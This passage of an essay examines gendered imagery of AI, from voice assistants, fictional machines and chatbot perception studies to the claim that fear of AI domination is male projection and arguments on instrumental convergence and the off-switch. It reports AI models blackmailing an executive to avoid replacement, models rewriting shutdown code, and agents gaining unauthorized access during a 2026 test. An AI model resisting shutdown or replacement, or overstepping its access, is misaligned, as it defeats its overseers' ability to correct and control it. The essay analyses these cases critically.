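Zylinska writes that "the end of man" is "a diagnosis of a political condition", not a psychological or biological one. Yet near the start of the book she says she cares "first and foremost" about the "unspoken anxieties, desires, and fantasies" in the story. Later she calls apocalyptic talk about the Anthropocene "an exercise in narcissism".

Some of this is compatible with a political diagnosis, since a critic can find a fantasy in a story without attributing it to a particular storyteller, as Cohn did with the strategists' images. But Zylinska also makes a claim about what particular people believe when she says that Silicon Valley's billionaires see themselves as having already become more than human.

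By 2026 Zylinska had gone further, calling tech leaders' hopes of immortality "a narcissistic denial" of the facts of existence and "a refusal to grow up" into the demands of living with others in the interview. These are claims about motive, and she offers no letters or interviews to support them. She had earlier joked to The Believer that people in tech want to defeat death because they can't bear to leave so much of their investors' money unspent, which is a different motive and has no obvious connection to masculinity.

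### Which dangers to prevent

People who accept precarity still have to decide which dangers to prevent. Zylinska says we shouldn't passively accept every intrusion, and mentions cancer cells, so she agrees that people should resist some threats. But a government can't use the idea of shared vulnerability to decide how to divide its money between vaccines, sea defences and research on AI safety. Suspicion of technical solutions isn't much help either. She lists nuclear power and geoengineering among the fixes that defenders of capitalism favour, but vaccines are technical fixes too.

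The word "precarity" also covers conditions that call for different responses. Everyone is mortal, but a mushroom picker lacks a steady income partly because of laws and employers, and people can change those. Zylinska criticized Rosin for making political decisions look natural. Calling insecure work the normal condition of our time risks the same mistake. Synthetic Zero's *Anthropocene Hubris* (2020), which groups Tsing with Bruno Latour and Timothy Morton, says that in this way of thinking precarity defines us and we are no longer "makers of worlds". Zylinska denies that Tsing is resigned, and she herself wants fairer relations. But to work for fairer relations, people have to believe they can remake at least part of the world.

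Zylinska could answer that she offers an ethical stance, not a risk assessment. That is a reasonable defence, because she disclaims large-scale solutions at the beginning, and a short book about how to live with danger doesn't have to rank the dangers. Her stance also has some practical use, since anyone who adopts it will ask who a plan to save humanity would leave behind, and she has good reason to worry that Mars and immortality would be an "escape hatch" for the rich. But the defence doesn't justify her dismissal of the plans themselves. An ethical stance can't determine whether a colony on Mars would survive a disaster on Earth, because that depends on engineering and supplies.

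### Her later writing on AI

Zylinska wrote more directly about AI in *The End of Man, One More Time*, a post from April 2018. She suggested that the renewed interest in AI was an unacknowledged response to climate change and other planetary problems, and said that a feminist counterapocalypse would not be against technology. Her *AI Art* (2020) develops both points. She argues that it makes little sense to set humans against machines, because people have always lived with tools. *We are all machines*, a review of the book in Burlington Contemporary, highlights her view that human creativity has always been technical at its core.

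The boldest claim in *AI Art* is that AI research looks like a "displacement activity", a substitute for facing the climate crisis. Zylinska cites a 2016 Guardian report that rising seas could flood the headquarters of Facebook and Google. She says she is not accusing AI researchers of denying climate change. But plenty of people worry about both AI and the climate, so to show displacement she would need evidence that AI takes money or attention that would otherwise have gone to the climate.

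Zylinska also grants that intelligent machines may "eventually pose a threat to the human species". In 2020 she thought this was not yet a worry, citing the cosmologist Max Tegmark's report that most AI researchers agreed. Estimates at the time put human-level machine intelligence between twenty years and several centuries away. That reassurance is now badly out of date, given Amodei's September 2026 warning about swarms of AI agents.

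Zylinska's best argument about AI has little to do with gender. Tegmark described the hope that engineers would build "beneficial AI" whose goals match those of humans. She replied that humans have never managed to align their goals with one another, even on the value of life. If machines are to follow human values, someone has to decide whose values those are. This does not make the task hopeless, since people who disagree about almost everything else can still agree that they don't want machines to kill them. Zylinska also thought government regulation would do more good than much of what companies call AI ethics, which she suspected them of using to avoid new laws.

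Since then she has written more about art than about the end of the world. Zylinska's *After AI Art* follows up the 2020 book, and Zylinska (2025), in *Bio-AI*, asks for a fairer hearing for large AI-generated installations that some critics dismiss as screensavers. In the 2026 interview she returned to apocalypse and said that people now prefer to talk about collapse. Collapse sounds more sober and makes people tired and resigned, whereas apocalypse frightened them but also promised transcendence. She objects to both, and to techno-utopian optimism, because they treat the future as settled. Her objection applies to anyone who is certain that superintelligence will save us or kill us, but not to Amodei, who is certain of neither.

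## Female assistants and male superintelligences

Voice assistants are real-world counterparts to the artificial women of fiction. Siri had a woman's voice when Apple launched it in the United States in 2011, and a few years later Amazon and Microsoft gave their assistants women's voices and names, Alexa and Cortana. Feminist critics often contrast these assistants with the machines that seize power in films, such as HAL and Skynet. They conclude that people imagine a machine as a woman if it serves them and as a man if it rules or threatens them. Counting examples should settle this claim about imagery, but one half could be true and the other false, because companies choose the assistants' voices while screenwriters invent the machines that seize power.

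### Assistants as servants and wives

The best-known criticism of female assistants is *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), which UNESCO published with the German government and EQUALS, a coalition working to narrow the digital gender gap. The title was Siri's reply when a user called it a bitch. By April 2019 Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", which UNESCO still considered submissive. UNESCO said that most leading assistants were "exclusively female or female by default", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Digital Assistants Enforce Gender Bias*. According to MIT Technology Review, it wanted companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore voices that sound genderless.

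This was a fair description of the assistants of 2019, but UNESCO's explanation was weaker. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* reports that UNESCO blamed the shortage of women on the teams that build assistants. But a mostly male team could just as easily have given its assistant a man's voice. Film-makers, who are also mostly men, have usually given their machines men's voices.

UNESCO also feared that polite replies to insults make sexist harassment seem normal, as the World Economic Forum reported in *Hey Siri, you're sexist, finds UN report on gendered technology* (2019). The replies alone can't show that they have this effect. Trinity College Dublin (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing it. In the experiment, 402 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The researchers told players whether each partner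 was a human or an AI, and gave the partners gender labels. Players exploited "female" AI partners, and distrusted "male" ones, more than human partners with the same labels. This suggests that a gender label is enough to change how people treat a machine, but the game did not test whether they then treat women worse.

*The Smart Wife* (2020), by the Australian researchers Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy, focuses more on the work that machines do. A smart wife is any device that takes over work wives have traditionally done without pay, including housework, reminders, comfort and sex. Their examples range from Alexa and robot vacuum cleaners to sex robots. They think such devices appeal to people because women have taken paid jobs while men have not taken on an equal share of the housework, which leaves many homes without someone to do the work wives used to do. They would prefer companies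 to give machines a wider range of personalities, including some that don't put up with abuse, rather than simply strip them of femininity, which would treat femininity as the problem.

Their explanation improves on UNESCO's because it gives a reason for the helper to be a woman, but it is also harder to test. If a vacuum cleaner counts as a wife because it cleans, an Alexa with a man's voice would count as one too.

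### Names and voices since 2019

The early assistants were not all female. In Britain, Siri started with a man's voice. In 2021 Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female voice by default and asked them to pick one during set-up. Amazon added a masculine voice the same year and let users call the assistant "Ziggy" instead of "Alexa". Google never gave its Assistant a person's name, and in 2019 it began to label the voices by colour and assign new users one at random. Microsoft withdrew its Cortana app from Windows in 2023.

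Among the assistants commonly used in 2026, Siri and Alexa have women's names, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot have names that suggest neither sex. Claude, the name of Anthropic's assistant, is usually a man's name. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported in 2023 that some employees said the name was a tribute to the information theorist Claude Shannon, while others said it was a friendly male name meant to offset Alexa, Siri and Cortana. If the second explanation is right, criticism of female assistants had already influenced Anthropic's choice of name.

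Offering a choice of voices addresses part of UNESCO's complaint, but users often keep the default, so the available options don't show which voices people hear.

### Sky and *Her*

In May 2024 a dispute over a ChatGPT voice called Sky revived the argument. OpenAI had offered Sky as one of five voices since the previous September. On 13 May it used Sky to demonstrate a new version of ChatGPT that could laugh, tease and respond at conversational speed. Many listeners thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who voices the operating system in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), and Altman posted the film's title that day.

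Johansson then said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had refused. He had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. She hired lawyers, and OpenAI withdrew Sky. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson. The Washington Post found documents and recordings that supported this. The actress's agent told the newspaper that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client.

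The casting records are evidence against deliberate imitation. However, Johansson recalls that when Altman approached her, he said users would find her voice comforting, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fast Company Middle East. This suggests that the head of a leading AI company associated a woman's voice with comfort, though OpenAI also offered male voices.

*Her* fits the claim about servants and rulers poorly. Theodore, a lonely man, chooses a female voice for his new operating system, which names itself Samantha. She sorts his email and becomes his girlfriend. But she learns far faster than he does, falls in love with hundreds of other people at the same time, and eventually leaves humanity behind with the other operating systems. The film's superintelligence is therefore a female assistant who stops serving Theodore but doesn't threaten anyone.

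### HAL, Skynet and Ultron

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), speaks in a calm man's voice and kills all but one of the crew. It is also as much an assistant as Siri is, since it runs the ship, reports faults and plays chess with the astronauts. It shows no sign of wanting to rule anyone, so it doesn't fit the figure of the male tyrant.

Skynet, the defence network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, has no voice or body in the first film. The male figure audiences remember is Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator, a soldier under Skynet's orders. In *Terminator Salvation* (2009), Skynet takes the face of a woman, Dr Serena Kogan, and it later appears as a man.

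Ultron is the best of the three examples. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), Tony Stark and another male scientist create it to keep the peace, and it decides to exterminate humanity. James Spader voices it. But Stark already has an assistant, JARVIS, which is named after a butler and speaks like one. He replaces it with FRIDAY, which has a woman's voice. A critic could use the same film to show that assistants are male or that they are female.

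Fiction also has many female AI tyrants. SHODAN, in the video game *System Shock* (1994), takes over a space station after a hacker removes her ethical limits, and comes to think of herself as a goddess. The Red Queen in *Resident Evil* (2002) appears as a young girl and kills everyone in an underground laboratory to contain a virus. In *I, Robot* (2004), VIKI turns an army of robots against humans to protect them from themselves. Cortana, the female AI after whom Microsoft named its assistant, helps a male soldier in the *Halo* games, but in *Halo 5* (2015) she tries to impose her rule on the galaxy.

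Some feminists have made the opposite claim about fiction. In a 2023 essay for Spike Art Magazine, Liara Roux wrote that dystopian stories often feminize AI as a "devouring mother", a figure she traces to the anxieties of male creators. Critics could then cite opposite images as evidence of the same male anxiety, as with the machine child and the machine mother.

### Counting the machines on screen

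In *Gendered AI*, a 2019 series on the blog Sci-fi interfaces, the designer Chris Noessel classified 327 AI characters in films and television programmes from 1927 to 2018 by attributes including apparent gender, obedience, goodness and intelligence. He did the coding alone, favoured well-known titles and left out games, so SHODAN is missing. He acknowledges these limits and says that his bias as a feminist may have affected the coding.

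Male characters outnumbered female ones by about two to one, and a smaller group was neither. Those proportions imply that roughly 174 of the 327 characters were male and 87 female. So even if male and female machines were equally likely to turn on humanity, a critic would find about twice as many male machines that did.

Noessel's comparisons of gender with the characters' other traits, also published on Sci-fi interfaces, only partly support the claim. Male machines were more likely than female ones to be either very evil or very good, while female machines tended towards the middle. He classed Skynet as genderfluid. Female machines were no more subservient than their share of the total would suggest, and were slightly underrepresented among those that simply obey. This surprised Noessel, who had *Ex Machina* and *Metropolis* in mind.

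Superintelligences were more often female or of neither gender than male, the reverse of what critics expect. But most of the characters on Sci-fi interfaces have only human-level intelligence, and Noessel warns that the result for superintelligences could be noise.

The most lopsided gender ratio on Sci-fi interfaces is among the masters of AI characters, where men outnumber women twelve to one. Two of the five female masters were Skynet in disguise. The typical ruler on screen is therefore a man who commands a machine, rather than a machine that people imagine as a man.

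Academic work has not established whether powerful fictional machines tend to be male. Molina García, Franco and Tajahuerce Ángel (2024), in *Artificial Women in Science Fiction Cinema*, analysed 83 artificial female characters and found the sexist stereotypes familiar from human female characters. They included no male machines, so their results can't be used to compare the power of male and female ones. The film study by Cave and colleagues counted male and female AI scientists, not machines.

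### How people gender a chatbot

Experiments avoid the problem of choosing examples. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports the best-known ones, five preregistered studies with 1,552 people in total. In the first, 501 people watched a short video of ChatGPT giving information, writing text, helping with code or summarizing an article. When the only options were male and female, 75 percent chose male. Others rated ChatGPT on an eight-point scale and also leaned toward male, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.42, where psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

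The second study, with 201 people, added "neutral" as an option for ChatGPT's gender. Of those given all three options, 93 percent chose neutral, 7 percent chose male and nobody chose female.

Wong and Kim then used a less direct method, asking people to give ChatGPT a human first name. In the third study, 81 percent of the names that participants classed as male or female were male, and in the fourth 85 percent were. The most common name was Chad, perhaps because it sounds like "chat", but the result hardly changed when the researchers removed every name beginning with "Ch". The preference suggests that male names come to mind first, though it doesn't show that people think of ChatGPT as a man.

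The fifth study matters most for the claim about servants and rulers. Of its 300 participants, half watched ChatGPT summarize a text and half watched it support a user emotionally, as a therapist might. The second group saw it as more female, with a medium effect size of 0.56, and only 31 percent of them placed it on the male side of the scale. ChatGPT was serving a user in both videos, so if service alone made people think of a woman, both groups should have leaned female. Wong and Kim attribute the difference to people associating competence with men and warmth with women.

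Later studies also find a weak male lean. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 46.6 percent considered them ungendered, 25.1 percent more male than female and 15.7 percent more female than male. Among those who leaned either way, about 62 percent leaned male, compared with 71 percent across Wong and Kim's studies. Differences between the samples and questions could explain the gap.

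In October 2026, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri had 1,060 American adults each hold five three-minute conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5 (*A Cracked Mirror*, 2026). The researchers instructed the model to be anything from very masculine to very feminine, and participants rated it from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). When the model was told to be neither, its average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. A model given no instruction about gender might have been rated differently.

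Models with masculine instructions seemed less masculine when discussing relationships than when discussing sport. The topic made less difference at the feminine end of the scale, though one participant rated a "very feminine" model as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts, like "my husband or brother".

A chatbot can easily seem gender-neutral in English, because "I" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender. Japanese has several words for "I", and *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) found that ChatGPT seemed masculine when it used *boku* or *ore* and feminine when it used *atashi*. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual health chatbot that used feminine forms for itself in Urdu, although its designers had not asked for them. One woman felt more at ease once she thought it was female, while others still called it a machine or a robot.

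### Competing explanations

The experiments support a contrast between expertise and care better than one between ruling and serving. None of them asked people to imagine a superintelligence, so they don't show how its power would affect the gender people give it. The contrast between expertise and care fits the assistants of the 2010s if their designers thought of the job as friendly help.

Companies say, more simply, that they tested voices and customers liked women's best. Amazon has said this about Alexa. The marketing researcher Sylvie Borau told the Associated Press that internet users prefer female bots and see them as more human. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), listeners also found a feminine voice more humanlike than a masculine one. They found an ambiguous voice the most robotic of the three and gave it an average of 3.93 on a scale from 1 (feminine)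 to 5 (masculine). A company that followed UNESCO's advice could therefore end up with an assistant that sounds less human and fairly masculine.

Market testing and stereotypes about service work are compatible explanations, since customers may prefer a woman's voice because they expect women to help. To find out whether stereotypes shape this preference, a company could test the same voices for different jobs, such as giving legal advice and reading bedtime stories. If people liked the woman's voice equally for both, stereotypes about service would explain little. Companies have mostly not published their tests.

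Film convention alone explains some cases. Amazon executives have named the female-voiced computer in *Star Trek* as an inspiration for Alexa, and Microsoft took Cortana from a game. Much of the reason that machines on screen are male may have nothing to do with AI. Sci-fi interfaces cites a study of 1,000 film scripts in which men had at least twice as many speaking parts as women, which is about the ratio of male to female AI characters.

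However, where only a voice or a pronoun marks a machine's gender, male characters outnumber female ones by five to one. Noessel checked whether a shortage of actresses could explain this, and found fewer than two men for every woman among the voice actors on a large job site. He suspects that writers treat male as the default and make a machine female when the plot needs a woman's body. That would also explain why machines that look exactly like humans are more often female, according to Sci-fi interfaces. This explanation doesn't assume that writers associate power with men or that a dominating AI mirrors its makers.

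The clearest link between masculinity and power in these sources appears in chatbots written by users. On Character.AI, a site where people write their own chatbots, the opening messages often cast the user as a friend or a new student and the other characters as bullying, rude or cold. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that the messages portrayed users as more feminine and less powerful than the other characters, who were mostly male when they had a gender. Members of the public invented these domineering men for their own entertainment, so AI builders' wishes can't fully explain them.

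## Whether fear of AI domination is male projection

Some critics see a male tyrant in forecasts about AI as well as in AI fiction, where such characters are less typical than critics suppose. Psychologists use the term "projection" for attributing one's own wishes or faults to someone else. These critics argue that powerful men expect a superintelligence to seize control because they would do so themselves if they had its abilities. The argument is about the men's motives, but writers who make it usually also claim that the danger is imaginary or much exaggerated.

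### Pinker, Chiang and the New Statesman

The best-known phrase for this idea comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who was answering a question from the website Edge about machines that think. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) writes that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and says it does not supply the goal. Despots want to rule, he argues, because natural selection shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He finds it telling that many "techno-prophets" never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate.

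Pinker's argument differs from the feminist critique. He explains domination by evolution and hormones, whereas feminist critics usually point to upbringing and institutions, and his peaceable female intelligence is as much a stereotype as Hinton's AI mother. He also doesn't accuse those who predict AI domination of wanting to rule the world themselves. His argument would hardly change if he had written "primate" instead of "alpha-male". He assured readers that progress was slow enough for engineers to add safeguards as they went, but this has held up poorly, since by September 2026 Amodei was asking for more time to add them.

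In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) compares runaway AI to technology companies. He begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies pursue their goals just as single-mindedly and ignore the consequences. Both lack insight, by which he means the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. In his view, billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates assume that a superintelligence would stop at nothing "because that's the attitude they adopted". Chiang blames capitalism. Gender plays no part in the essay, and his explanation would apply equally to a woman running the same company.

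Kielos-Marçal (2024) made the full feminist version of this argument in *Why men shouldn't control artificial intelligence*, published in the New Statesman in March 2024. The subtitle calls existential anxiety about AI "just patriarchy's fear of itself", and she says that when Musk describes his fear of AI, "he is talking about himself". She blames a "patriarchal imagination" in which every relationship is one of domination, so AI has to be either a servant or a master. In her view, it also leads people to picture the first tool as a man's spear and therefore to expect technology to conquer. She replies that archaeologists and anthropologists increasingly think women invented sharpened sticks to gather food and that people later adapted them for hunting. In 2023, DAME's *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI* had complained that pundits treat AI as something to conquer or surrender to, never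 to cooperate with.

### Whether the diagnosis fits

The evidence for projection is mostly a resemblance between the feared machine and the man who fears it. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Ted Chiang by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, uses a parody to show how easy such resemblances are to find. In the parody, Einstein imagines stars that suck in everything around them because he is a superstar who helped science departments take money from the humanities. Alexander says he hesitates to call a patient's fear projection unless he knows the patient very well. He has seen amateur therapists tell a woman who thinks her husband hates their children that she must hate them herself, and then learn that the husband was abusing the children.

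The diagnosis also gets the history wrong. Alexander points out that the theory came from Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley's tycoons took it up later. Chiang's own essay contains another problem for the diagnosis. He rejects the idea that companies spread fear of AI to distract people from their business practices, because Mark Zuckerberg, who had most to gain from a distraction, was "pretty complacent" about AI. But if ruthless businessmen project their ruthlessness onto machines, Zuckerberg, whose company's motto was "Move fast and break things", should have been among the most frightened.

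Musk fits the projection reading better, though not perfectly. His warning that whoever develops a superintelligence could become "an immortal dictator" is explicitly about the people who build AI. He might still be projecting, but he recognizes that a man in his position could be the danger.

Kielos-Marçal weakens her case when she describes the feared scenarios. She first says that men like Musk imagine an AI intent on conquest, but later observes that the machines in these stories are "not motivated by desire or violence" and follow a single abstract principle, such as making paper clips, with a logic that is completely rational and completely insane. The second description is accurate, and it doesn't fit an alpha male. She could reply that reason without care is also a masculinist ideal, as Lloyd's history of philosophy suggests. That would be a better argument than projection, because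 it challenges an assumption about how the machine reasons and doesn't depend on knowing what Musk secretly wants.

### Seeking power without wanting it

Chiang gives one reason for dismissing the danger that does not rely on anyone's psychology. He writes that superintelligence is so vague an idea that we could just as well imagine a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. People who worry about AI answer that such a mathematician would still have a reason to acquire more computers.

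The general form of that answer is instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals would all find resources, power and self-preservation useful. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gave an early version. It argues that a chess-playing robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for people's safety, unless its designers take special precautions. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

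Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks even the word "drive" is misleading, because it suggests an urge. He notes that nobody says people have a drive to file tax returns, though most people file them because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He lists five things that would similarly help an agent achieve almost any goal: continuing to exist, keeping its goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and having more resources. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to seek all five.

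Pinker's remark that being smart is not the same as wanting something is close to what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom also makes a projection argument, using an example from Yudkowsky. Covers of pulp science fiction magazines used to show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found her attractive and apparently didn't consider whether an alien would. Pinker infers from the gap between intelligence and goals that a machine need not want to rule us, while Bostrom infers that it need not want anything we would recognize, including our welfare, and that it could take our resources to compute digits of pi.

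### The robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee to explain why a machine might disable its off-switch. In his slides, the robot reasons that it must complete the errand, that it would fail if it were dead, and that it must therefore disable the switch. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 argument in which Russell developed the example further in response to Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who had written that intelligence no more produces a drive for domination than horns do.

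In Russell's version, the robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. Suppose that success is worth 1, and that a person nearby will switch the robot off first with probability *p*. If the robot does nothing, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. It also has a button that disables the person. If pressing the button carries no penalty and always works, the expected reward rises to 1, so the robot presses it whenever *p* is above zero. Russell stressed that he had put in no emotions of power, domination or hatred, and no testosterone.

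His conclusion follows, but only from several premises:

1. The robot chooses whatever action it expects to serve its goal best.
2. The goal is fixed, and nothing except coffee counts.
3. The robot understands that if someone switches it off, the coffee will not arrive.
4. There is some chance that someone will do so.
5. The robot can prevent this at little cost or risk to its errand.

*You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, states the third premise explicitly and adds that the argument describes what happens if nobody takes steps to prevent it.

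Zador attacked the fifth premise, arguing that people might fight back or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button leads someone to stop the robot with probability *q*, the robot's expected payoff from pressing is 1 − *q*, and it should press only if *q* is smaller than *p*, the risk of being switched off if it doesn't. With a one percent risk of being switched off and a fifty percent risk of retaliation, it should not press. This is a good reply about a weak robot, but a more capable machine would find ways to lower *q*, so the reply is least reassuring about a superintelligence. Zador added that people think of killing because humans so often resort to it, which is a projection argument about the whole species.

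LeCun disputed the second premise. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid", he said, to leave safeguards out of the goal. If they subtract a penalty of 1 or more for harming a person, the robot will never press the button. Russell objected that they would have to think of everything in advance. A penalty for hurting people does not stop the robot from putting a barrier around its off-switch, which was another of Zador's suggestions and is one of the things Russell wants to prevent. Russell also cited Facebook as a case where capable people had already given a very powerful system the wrong goal. By LeCun's own account, the company had stopped maximizing clicks because of the problems that caused.

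LeCun also objected that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom had considered a similar case. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paper clips could keep acquiring resources to recount them, if no other action served its goal better and using resources carried no penalty. Whether a real machine would behave this way depends on how its designers write the goal and how much they penalize effort.

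Russell himself wants designers to give up the fixed goal. In slides by Russell (2019), a robot does not know whether an action would be good for the person it serves. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose it estimates a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, the person will allow a good action and stop a bad one, which gives an expected value of 6. The robot therefore gains by letting the person switch it off, provided it stays uncertain and the person judges well.

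A feminist critic of detached reason can draw on this remedy, because she and Russell both object to a machine that pursues one fixed purpose regardless of how it affects everyone else. But Russell objects because he thinks the design would be dangerous, and the charge of projection was supposed to discredit that conclusion.

### Whether real systems plan like the robot

The strongest objections to instrumental convergence concern its first premise, that an AI system will have lasting goals, and none of them depends on claims about men. Developers do not write a goal into a chatbot, and the goals it appears to have after training can change with the wording of a request. A system whose aims keep changing has little reason to gather power for any of them. A critic can also doubt that training produces long-range plans, since a system might do well by imitating what people usually write or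 do next. This doubt is weaker for agents that developers train to finish long tasks, because that training rewards planning.

The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complains that Russell and LeCun argued past each other. He thinks they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power serves the goals a machine would probably have, or that a machine learns to seek power in training. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence*, used decision theory to examine the first question, asking which choices an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom had predicted, but thought these biases give only weak support to Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe. His criticism is more damaging than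 Pinker's because he examines the inference from goals to means instead of merely suspecting the people who make it.

In 2025 Anthropic tested how models from several companies behaved when given control of a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. Many of the models threatened to expose him. The researchers had deliberately made blackmail an easy way for the model to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen outside a test. It does show that current models can resort to blackmail without being asked to.

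But instrumental convergence does not explain all of the results. Some models also resorted to blackmail when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. An agent concerned only with achieving its goal would have no reason to resist a replacement that would pursue it equally well. Bostrom himself had noted that software agents may care less about their own survival than about whether something with their goals survives. The models may instead have imitated people or fictional machines that fight to survive in the text they were trained on.

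Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary* as a hoax to embarrass feminist scholarship. In it, a fictitious scholar claims that AI is dangerous because its programmers feed it masculinist data, and that white men fear it will subordinate them as they have subordinated others. The second claim parodies the projection argument. The first is a different argument, and a more sensible one than the hoaxers intended. If models copy domination from human writing, men's fantasies could contribute to a real danger, and researchers could test this by changing the training text. They would still have to separate the effects of masculinity from those of the ordinary wish to stay alive, which women's writing presumably also contains.

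Also in 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models rewrote the shutdown program so that they could finish. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that conflicting instructions had caused this, and found that the models they tested complied once told clearly that shutdown came first. Palisade later reported that some other models interfered even when explicitly told not to. Finishing the problems is a small-scale version of fetching the coffee, but a model heavily trained to complete tasks might remove an obstacle out of habit, without reasoning about the consequences of its own shutdown.

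The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened outside a simulation. The institute METR investigated it briefly and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer in their test worked. If so, they broke into another company for a mundane purpose, and they resemble the coffee robot much more than a despot. Still, this was one incident, during a test of hacking ability, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its actions. The incident is better evidence that agents will take unauthorized access than that they seek lasting power or resist shutdown.

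### Who gives the machine its goal

Instrumental convergence is about what a machine would do to reach a goal. It doesn't address who chooses the goal, which is much of what worries the projection critics. Russell would consider a robot safe if it always let its owner switch it off, but that robot would also be ideal for an owner who wants to dominate other people.

Chiang says he worries less about a machine becoming conscious than about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He later told the journalist Ezra Klein, in remarks quoted by *Ted Chiang*, that most fears of technology are really fears of how capitalism will use it against us. The programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could erode liberal democracy by working as intended, because it would concentrate capital further. Malik (2024), in *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*,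 sees democracy and social control as central to the debate. He compares today's technology leaders with H. G. Wells, who imagined an educated elite imposing a benevolent world government on people whose silence would count as consent.

Some people who take instrumental convergence seriously share this worry. Bengio said in the 2019 debate that someone might release a dangerous AI out of greed for power, and that it wouldn't have to be superintelligent to do great harm. Russell compared social media and fossil fuel companies with machines that pursue a fixed objective, and saw the companies as early examples of the problem. Chiang also likened corporations to runaway AI, but took the likeness as a sign that the fear of AI was misplaced.

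Feminist critics also ask who makes decisions about AI and who bears the consequences. Kielos-Marçal argues that treating AI as a servant or a master distorts regulation, because it seems to leave a choice between no rules and a ban, while systems already in use escape enforceable limits. DAME mentions facial recognition that fails to identify people of colour and commentators who seldom consult experts on colonialism. A government can act on these complaints without deciding whether Musk's fear of AI is projection. But to show that masculinity matters here, beyond profit and rivalry, a critic would need to compare organizations that face similar pressures but hold different ideals of leadership.

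The builders' ambition could also make the coffee robot's mistake more likely. Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 debate, pointed out that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. LeCun was counting on designers not to be stupid, but even competent designers can leave out a safeguard when their company is rushing to beat its rivals.

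## Gender differences in concern about AI risk

In polls, women are generally warier of AI than men. This seems to be the opposite of what one might expect if powerful men fear a domineering AI because they see themselves in it. But most polls measure how people feel about AI overall, which can't stand in for their views on present harms, such as lost jobs and abuse, or on extinction and loss of control. A person can dislike chatbots without expecting a catastrophe, or use AI every day and still think it could kill everyone.

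### General unease

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report two surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. In August 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its randomly recruited panel. Between August and October it surveyed 1,013 AI experts, found among authors and speakers at 21 conferences. Pew asked both groups whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Among the public, 55 percent of women and 46 percent of men were more concerned than excited, compared with 24 percent of women and 11 percent of men among the experts.

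Pew also asked both groups what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. In February 2026, it asked the public a similar question about society and published the results in *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026). For *Artificial Intelligence*, the polling company YouGov asked 1,122 American citizens in August 2025 about AI's effects on society, without specifying a time period.

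| Who answered | Men expecting good effects | Women expecting good effects | Men expecting bad effects | Women expecting bad effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, August 2024 | 22% | 12% | 32% | 37% |
| US AI experts, August to October 2024 | 63% | 36% | 12% | 23% |
| US citizens, August 2025 | 37% | 28% | 44% | 46% |
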